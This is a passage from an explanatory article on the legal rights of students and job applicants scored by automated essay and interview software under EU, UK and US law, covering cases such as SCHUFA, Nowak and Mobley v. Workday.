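Applicants also lack an ally like a Texas school district, which can compare hundreds of essays with their scores and has its own reasons to dispute them. The Lowell teacher became suspicious after seeing three doubtful scores, but an applicant sees only their own rejection and can't tell whether the same fault affected many others.

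Employers could therefore catch more mistakes by looking for them than by waiting for complaints. A recruiter could regularly score a random sample of rejected interviews without seeing the software's scores, then invite back anyone the software had clearly underrated, provided the job was still open. An employer could also let applicants read the transcript and mark any wrong words before the software scores it. Some applicants would be tempted to improve their answers too, so someone would have to check the changes against the recording.

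## What rights and duties apply in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

Data protection law in both places already gives candidates some rights over their scores. The EU's AI Act will add duties for companies that sell scoring engines and for the organisations that use them, but most of them don't apply until December 2027. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. It has its own version of EU data protection law, which it relaxed in February 2026, and a separate rule on who may mark exams in England.

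### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Failing an exit exam or being turned down for a job would normally be significant enough, while a low mark on a practice essay would not.

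Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. An organisation can therefore break the rule even if no candidate objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

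Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. Necessity is more promising for large employers. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to draw up a shortlist.

An employer can argue that a decision isn't based "solely" on automated processing, and so falls outside Article 22, because the software only advises and a recruiter decides. The CJEU limited that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would have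 had to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have owed the woman nothing under Article 22.

An employer that ranks 200 recorded interviews by score and opens only the top 20 seems similar to the lender in the SCHUFA case. The case is harder when an employer gives the score 40% of the weight. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the CJEU didn't say how much less influence would still be enough for the rule to apply.

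Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling requires the credit agency, SCHUFA, to comply with Article 22, and not just the lender. An interview-software company doesn't necessarily have the same duty. SCHUFA produced scores on its own account, whereas a company that scores interviews only on an employer's instructions is usually a "processor" in data protection law. The employer, as "controller", remains responsible to the applicant.

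### What an explanation has to contain

When a decision falls under Article 22, the person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The CJEU explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

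The organisation has to describe, in terms the person can follow, how it used their data to reach the result. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step in the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how much the outcome would have changed if the data had been different.

This kind of explanation would suit a scored interview. The applicant with a score of 64 was rejected because speech recognition garbled an answer. If the employer told her that a correct transcript would have scored 73, she would know exactly what to challenge. The weights for the 768 numbers that a language model produced from her words would be of little use to her. An employer can find such alternative scores by changing the answer and scoring it again, several times if the engine is a prompted model.

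A truthful explanation can also show that a score is invalid. If a university told a student that longer sentences would have raised the mark on a psychology essay by four points, the student would have good grounds to question whether sentence length should affect the mark.

Companies often refuse to explain their software, claiming it is a trade secret. According to Data Protection Report, the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling requires a company that makes this argument to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

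### Exam answers as personal data

The right to see one's own data is broader, because it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed a professional exam in 2009 and unsuccessfully challenged the result. He then asked the accountants' institute for his personal data. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, according to the CJEU's press release.

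The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that a candidate's written answers are personal data, because they reflect the candidate's knowledge and reasoning. An examiner's comments are also personal data, because they record an opinion of the candidate's performance. The same reasoning should cover a scoring engine's marks and feedback, and interview transcripts, though Nowak's exam involved no software.

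People can normally have inaccurate personal data corrected, but candidates can't use the Nowak ruling to correct a wrong answer after the exam. As EU Law Analysis (2017) explains, they could ask for a correction if, for example, a cover sheet is missing or their script was confused with someone else's. Candidates also have no right to the exam questions.

A garbled transcript is like the mixed-up script, because it attributes words to a candidate who never said them. An applicant may therefore have a stronger claim to a corrected transcript than to a higher score, since an employer could defend the score as an opinion. But the correction helps only if the employer then rescores the transcript.

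### The AI Act's rules for education and hiring

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. Its high-risk list includes systems that decide admission to education, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating during tests. In employment, the list includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and those used for promotion and dismissal. It therefore covers both essay-scoring engines and interview-scoring software.

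The Act's high-risk rules exempt systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow preparatory task. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. An engine used as a second check on human markers could therefore be exempt, but not if it were the main marker. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as an interview engine that rates an applicant's dependability.

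The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers have to:

- manage the system's risks, and train and test it on relevant, sufficiently representative data that they have examined for bias
- document how it works, state its level of accuracy and make it keep logs
- design it so that people can oversee it and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it
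- assess whether it meets the requirements, register it and monitor it once it is in use.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people with enough authority to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell candidates they are using it. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess its likely effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system.

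These requirements go well beyond a New York bias audit, but providers of education and hiring tools can assess their own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require evidence that interview scores predict job performance.

A university can become a provider without intending to. The Act treats an organisation as the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A department that sets up an ordinary chatbot to mark degree coursework could therefore take on a provider's longer list of duties.

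Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so an employer couldn't avoid it by having a recruiter make the final choice.

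### What already applies and what has been postponed

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to software that judges the mood of a written essay. A speaking test may still measure how often someone pauses, but an interview system that inferred from those pauses that an applicant was nervous would probably be illegal.

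Since August 2, 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This would cover a voice agent that conducts job interviews.

The main high-risk duties were due to start on the same day. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for education and employment systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, the Act doesn't require a provider to test a scoring engine for bias or a deployer to tell candidates about the engine.

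It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed. It is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. If a candidate relies on it before December 2027, the organisation will probably argue that no scoring engine legally counts as high-risk yet.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could keep selling an old interview engine without complying with the new rules, but one that regularly updates its model may soon lose the exemption.

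### The UK's rules on automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

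An employer in the UK can now reject applicants by software alone without meeting one of the three EU exceptions, though it still needs a lawful basis for using their data. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. In every case, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't require the organisation to change the decision.

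These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO asks whether a person could really influence the decision before it took effect and had the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A recruiter who approves a list of rejections without looking at the applications fails this test. Because the test concerns what reviewers are able to do, a reviewer could pass it and still be swayed by the machine's score, as people were in the experiments on human checking.

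More than 30 employers described their hiring tools to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, although most believed their tools only supported human decisions. They had therefore not put the required safeguards in place. The employers took part voluntarily, so the report can't show how common the problem is, but companies willing to talk to a regulator are unlikely to have the worst practices.

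The ICO's *Key findings* also say that most privacy notices were too vague, and that many employers hadn't fully checked their tools for unfair outcomes. Some tools scored interview transcripts, and others used the language, tone and content of candidates' speech to predict personality. The ICO saw no emotion detection in video interviews. If software automatically rejects an applicant based on a yes-or-no question, such as whether they may legally work in the UK, the ICO doesn't count that as a decision, because the software only applies a fixed rule. Rejecting everyone below a certain interview score is different, because the software has evaluated the candidates.

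The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example of good practice in which a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and responses, with access to other material such as CVs, before deciding. Reviewing only the highest scorers isn't enough. In another ICO example, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 places. Spending even three minutes on each would take 500 hours. Many employers might do better to admit that the software decides and provide a proper way to challenge its decisions.

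The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells jobseekers that an employer with a valid reason may lawfully reject applicants who score below a set threshold before any recruiter sees their applications, as long as the safeguards are in place.

The ICO's detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), was published for consultation on March 31 and was still a draft in August. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, under the draft, organisations should give people information about their particular decision and not just repeat a privacy notice. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the finished code into account where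 relevant, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria don't bind UK courts, because both came after the UK left the EU, but judges may take them into account. Nowak is older and still matters, though the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 limits its effect. Under the Act, an exam body can refuse to give candidates the answers they recorded during an exam, but it can't use this exemption to withhold the marks or the examiner's comments. If a candidate asks before the results are out, the exam body can delay its reply until five months after the request or 40 days after the results, whichever comes first.

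Under the exemption, a candidate whose work is marked by machine may get the engine's score and comments but not the essay needed to check them. The exemption defines an exam broadly, as an assessment of knowledge, intelligence, skill or ability, so an employer might try to use it to withhold answers from a recorded skills test.

### Why England doesn't allow AI as the sole marker

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, told awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. One reason is that they describe an assessor as "a person" who marks work or reviews marking, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains. Gateway, an awarding organisation, applies the ban on AI as sole marker to its own marking and to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

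The other reason is caution. Ofqual (2024) argued that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair, and that it needed more evidence before allowing AI to mark alone. Better engines could address the concern about accuracy, but the rules would still have to change before software could count as a person.

Ofqual still allows computer marking where human experts have set fixed rules, such as an answer key, because it doesn't consider this to be AI. A feature-based engine is harder to classify, because its formula is fixed but no expert chose the weights.

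It is also unclear how much a person has to do. Williamson leaves this question open, but writes in one place that AI may not be the "sole or primary marker", which is stricter than the usual wording. The Texas system would almost certainly break the rule, since most essays there get only the engine's score. An examiner who reads each script and then considers the machine's mark would probably comply, but one who approves machine marks in bulk might not.

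Ofqual published a new version of its policy on July 16, 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and growth. In its announcement, which BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces, Ofqual said that "our regulatory approach remains the same", so the rule against marking by AI alone appears to stand.

### A student whose essay was marked by AI

Suppose a student in an EU country fails an important exam and suspects that nobody read the essay. The student should write to the body responsible for the result, usually the exam authority or university, rather than the software company. The student can ask for the essay, the scores and any comments, and ask whether the marking was solely automated. The body normally has a month to reply, although national law may restrict access to exam data.

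If no person was meaningfully involved, the student can also demand an explanation of the kind described in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The right to a human review is less certain, because a public exam authority may rely on a national law that authorises automated marking, and the student would then have the safeguards in that law. If there is no such law, and neither of the other exceptions applies, the automated mark was unlawful. The student can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court, though neither is likely to re-mark the essay.

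The quickest way to challenge a GCSE or A level mark in England is to ask the school to request a review of marking from the exam board. Under Ofqual's definition, the reviewer has to be a person. If the board had used AI as the sole marker, the student could complain to the board and then to Ofqual, which can act against the board. Schools can also obtain marked scripts through the boards' procedures, so the data protection exemption matters less for these exams.

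Ofqual's rule doesn't cover university degrees, so a student at an English university has to rely on the university's appeals process and the new Article 22C. If software alone produced a mark with a significant effect, the university must let the student contest it and obtain human intervention. The student complaints adjudicator can't overrule academic judgement, but data protection law can require the university to have a person look at the mark. Article 22C doesn't apply if a lecturer actually read the essay and chose the mark.

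### An applicant rejected after a scored interview

The applicant with the garbled transcript should write to the employer, which is normally the controller even if another company's software scored the interview. In both the EU and the UK, she can ask for the recording, the transcript, her score and any notes about her without having to prove that the decision was automated. The transcript alone may reveal the mistake. She can also have inaccurate personal data corrected.

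If the software rejected her without meaningful human involvement, she can ask how it calculated the score, have a person review her case and contest the rejection. In the EU she can also argue that the employer had no right to decide this way. A UK employer can more easily defend automation, so her better argument there is that the employer failed to provide these safeguards. If she has a stammer or another disability that affected the score, equality law in both places may also have required the employer to offer a suitable alternative.

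Since June 19, 2026, UK organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The applicant should complain to the employer first and can then go to the ICO. In the EU, she can go straight to the national authority. She may also be able to claim compensation in court if a breach of data protection law caused her harm.

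None of these laws entitles her to the job, or even to the second interview she would have got with a score of 73. If the employer takes the usual month to answer her request for data, it may have hired someone by then. She would do better to ask for a human review as soon as the rejection arrives, without waiting for the data.

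## What rights and duties apply in the United States?

The United States has no general data protection law like the EU's GDPR, and no federal statute deals specifically with AI scoring. Rejected applicants rely mainly on discrimination law, which doesn't include a general right to an accurate score. The applicant with the garbled transcript could challenge her score in several ways in Europe, but she would have few options under US federal law unless she could link the error to something like a disability or her national origin.

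### When an employer has to show that a test works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate laws cover disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age. All three forbid intentional discrimination. They also restrict practices with a disparate impact, which look neutral but exclude one group more than another. A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps:

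1. The applicant shows a significant gap between groups and identifies the practice that caused it.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with a smaller gap.

Validity evidence matters at the second step. In the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, four federal agencies described the evidence they would accept, which can come from criterion, content or construct validation. A test's reputation or its publisher's casual assurances can't replace that evidence. The Guidelines don't bind courts, but lawyers still plan with them in mind. Creel and Rynarzewska, in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, expect AI cases to depend on statistics, including the four-fifths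 rule, and on the business-necessity defence.

Under Title VII, an employer therefore needs validity evidence only as a defence. If its tool produces no gap between groups, the employer doesn't have to show that the tool predicts anything, and even hiring at random would normally be legal. An employer whose tool does produce a gap may keep using it if the validity evidence is good enough.

The defence is easier in age cases because the employer has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which may not require a validation study. This matters because the largest group in the leading AI case is suing over age.

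### The federal retreat since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination laws, published guidance on checking AI hiring tools for disparate impact but later deleted it. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) mentions a June 2026 federal memo arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, but the article is weak evidence for the memo because it gives a Connecticut law Colorado's bill number.

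None of this changes the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal it. As Creel and Rynarzewska point out, applicants can still sue, and a later administration could start enforcing the law again.

The EEOC had brought few AI cases even before the order. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, counts none, while Creel and Rynarzewska count one, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup. The counts probably differ because they define AI differently. The EEOC said iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected older applicants, which requires only a date of birth and a simple rule. The EEOC's retreat may hurt applicants more by reducing investigations than by reducing lawsuits, because the EEOC can demand a company's records, while a rejected applicant usually sees only a short email.

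### Mobley v. Workday: can applicants sue the software company?

Workday sells human-resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

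US discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers have handed it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software performs that function. She rejected Workday's argument that the law covers employers and employment agencies but not software companies.

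Lin used examples to show when a software maker counts as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthday and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin also imagined a company that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know about the discrimination, so if the company weren't liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for it.

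The same order dismissed three other kinds of claim. Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. He also hadn't alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, and knowing about a disparate impact isn't the same as intending it. His claim that Workday had helped employers break California's discrimination law failed because he hadn't alleged that any specific employer discriminated against him, but Lin let him amend that claim.

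At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin accepted more than 100 rejections across many employers as enough to make a disparate impact plausible, but they wouldn't prove much at trial. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. For someone with a 2% chance each time, the probability would be 13%, even without discrimination.

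### The age collective and the 2026 rulings

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a low standard. Its only direct effect was that eligible people would be told about the case, and Workday could challenge the collective again after both sides had exchanged evidence. Lin reasoned that the members shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendations disadvantaged older applicants, even if employers weighed those recommendations differently.

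On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that applicants can't bring these claims, so an applicant in Chicago or Atlanta may not have one. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the courts' disagreement will remain for now.

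The March order also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that nothing in the complaint showed how the software could have detected either condition. The plaintiffs then added an allegation that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, and Lin let the claim proceed on June 22.

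The June ruling also let plaintiffs from other states use California's discrimination law. They had alleged that Workday designed its tools at its California headquarters and carried out the screening from there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be liable under that law without proof that its customers are liable. If the ruling survives an appeal, applicants across the country could use California law against software companies based in the state. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add it.

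A separate order in late May could make it harder to learn what companies know about their tools. A magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over bias-testing data that its lawyers had selected and used for legal advice. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, says the plaintiffs can still get the underlying facts about how the tools performed. They could run their own analysis, but they would have to pay experts to repeat work that Workday may already have done.

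### What remains unproven

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. It isn't even settled how many of the plaintiffs the software scored.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the collective's members. It says the disputed features came from two companies and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says the data contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age.

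Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens the inference that Workday's AI caused Mobley's long run of rejections. But it doesn't show that the features are harmless, because most applications fail at any employer. Researchers could test this better by comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. They would first have to find or estimate the applicants' ages.

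Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its tools consider only job qualifications and that customers control their own hiring. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If the plaintiffs lose, they could still sue individually, but few could afford the experts needed to prove a disparate impact.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: a score as a consumer report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in January 2026. They argue that Eightfold's match score, a 0-to-5 rating of an applicant's likelihood of success, is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers credit reports and background checks by outside companies. They don't have to prove bias to win on this claim.

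If they are right, applicants would gain most of the rights that discrimination law doesn't give them. An employer would have to tell applicants about the report and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it would have to give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The reporting company would have to investigate disputed information, usually within 30 days, and correct any errors.

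The timing is especially valuable because an applicant could see a mistake before the employer made its final decision, though the employer generally wouldn't have to keep the job open until the investigation ended. The right covers disputes over inaccurate information, so it would help someone whose report lists the wrong employer more than someone who thinks a score of 2 should have been a 4.

Whether Eightfold's scores count as consumer reports may depend on where its data come from. The *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* alleges that the company collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity that applicants never included in their applications. National Law Review reports that Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. Gathering outside data would make Eightfold look more like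 a credit agency. A company that scores only an applicant's recorded answers could argue that it has compiled nothing, so a win for Kistler might not help people who take automated interviews.

In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the law covered algorithmic employment scores, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the law without it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026, and does not seem to have ruled on it yet.

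Even a narrow win for applicants could be expensive for the industry. Damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. If 100,000 applicants were each subject to one such violation, they could claim a total of $10 million to $100 million without showing that they would have got the job.

### Disputes over video interviews

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against Intuit and HireVue on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and was seeking a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a HireVue video interview, then rejected her with feedback that included advice to "practice active listening".

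Disability law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments to their hiring procedures, so the complainant may have a claim over her Intuit interview even if the scoring engine worked as intended. HireVue's chief executive denied that Intuit had used an AI assessment in the interview. If that is correct, the claim about biased AI scoring fails, but the claim about captioning is unaffected. The complaint went to government civil-rights agencies, not a court, and no outcome appears to be public.

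In *Baker v. CVS Health*, Brendan Baker relied on an older Massachusetts law that forbids employers to use lie detectors on job applicants. He argued that CVS's AI video interview amounted to a lie detector because it analysed facial expressions to help judge qualities such as integrity. The court allowed the claim to proceed in 2024, but the case later settled, as Creel and Rynarzewska report, so there is no ruling on whether Baker was right. Still, the case shows that a seller that says its software can judge honesty may have trouble arguing that it isn't a lie detector.

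### What state laws give an applicant

Several states have passed laws on AI in hiring, but most of these laws entitle applicants to little more than a notice. New York City's bias-audit law is separate from the state rules in the table.

| State rule | In force from | What an applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview law | January 1, 2020 | Notice and an explanation before AI analyses a recorded interview, a choice whether to consent, and deletion of the video on request |
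| California civil-rights rules | October 1, 2025 | Confirmation that discrimination law covers automated tools; bias testing, or a lack of it, can count as evidence |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | January 1, 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring |
| Texas AI act | January 1, 2026 | Protection against intentional discrimination through AI, but not against disparate impact alone |
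| California privacy rules | January 1, 2027 | Notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out with exceptions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Notice and disclosure; apparently also correction of wrong data and human review after a rejection |
| Connecticut SB 5 | October 1, 2027 | Written notice naming the product, the data it analyses and how it assesses them |

Illinois employers must disclose that they use AI, but it is unclear how much more they must tell applicants. In May 2026, the state proposed requiring them to name the product, its developer and the data it collects, but it withdrew the proposal on June 2. Connecticut's law specifies what a notice must contain, so notices there should be more useful, although knowing the product's name won't explain an applicant's score.

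Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to assess their systems' risks and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, the US Department of Justice joined the suit, and in May the state replaced the act with SB 26-189. The new law requires notice and disclosure instead of risk-management programmes and annual assessments. Correction and review are a poor substitute for testing because they help only applicants who know something went wrong.

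Colorado was still taking comments on detailed rules in October 2026. xAI can ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final rules, so a court could delay enforcement beyond January.

California is the only state in the table with an opt-out from automated decisions in general. An employer can avoid offering it by letting applicants appeal to a person with the authority to change the result. It can also refuse an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess ability and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Validity can therefore matter in California even when there is no gap between groups. But the employer initially decides whether its own tool works. The rules also apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, so employers have a reason, as in Europe, to claim that a recruiter is really deciding.

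An executive order in December 2025 set up a federal programme to challenge state AI laws, but the order can't cancel them by itself. Epstein Becker Green reports that the main bill under discussion in Congress would leave states free to regulate how employers use AI.

### School tests

No federal law addresses whether software may score a school test. But federal education law requires states to use their main school tests only for purposes for which the tests are valid and reliable, in line with professional testing standards, which gives the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* some indirect legal force. States submit their evidence to the US Department of Education for outside review. A bad review puts pressure on the state but doesn't give any student a new score.

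Parents have a federal right to see their child's education records and ask for errors to be corrected. They could use it if a school had recorded another student's score, but not to dispute the judgement behind a grade. Discrimination law is also weaker in education than in hiring. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under the federal law against racial discrimination in schools. Only the government can act on disparate impact under that law, so the federal retreat from enforcement removes more protection in education than in employment.

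Students therefore depend mostly on state rescoring rules, such as those in New Jersey and Texas, and those rules can differ greatly. If a state has no such rules, the Constitution may be students' strongest remaining protection.

### Due process and secret formulas

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away someone's liberty or property without due process, meaning a fair procedure. It binds public bodies such as school districts but not private employers. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court treated the diploma that students expected to earn as property. The court ruled that Florida couldn't withhold diplomas from students who failed a test until the state showed that the test covered what its schools taught, which is validity evidence based on test content. Courts are much more reluctant to second-guess an educator's judgement of one student's work.

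In the closest case about a secret score, Houston's school district used a statistical model called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results. A teacher could lose their job over a low score. The software company SAS treated the formula and code as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find data-entry or coding errors in their value-added scores, and such an error could end a career. The judge rejected their separate argument that the scoring model was too irrational to use at all. A public body may therefore be allowed to use an imperfect formula but still have to let people check its results. The district settled that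 October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they couldn't verify.

The ruling is useful to students, but it came from one trial judge, before any trial, and other courts don't have to follow it. Essay scores are also easier to check than the Houston teachers' scores, because a qualified reader can score an essay without knowing anything about the engine, while nobody could estimate a teacher's effect by looking at the teacher's work. A state that offers prompt, independent human rescoring would therefore have a good defense against a due process claim, even if it kept its engine secret. A student denied a diploma would have a stronger case if the state refused rescoring or charged a fee the family couldn't pay. No American court seems to have decided such a case.

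### The Texas districts' lawsuit

School districts generally can't use the Fourteenth Amendment against their own state, so the Texas districts that objected to automated scoring relied on state law. Texas requires an independent body to find a school test valid and reliable before students take it. The districts sued in August 2024, arguing that the state hadn't met this requirement for its redesigned test, and a trial judge temporarily stopped the state from publishing that year's school ratings.

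The state won on appeal in July 2025 and in August published the delayed 2024 ratings along with the 2025 ratings. The ruling allowed publication but did not establish that the engine had scored the essays accurately.
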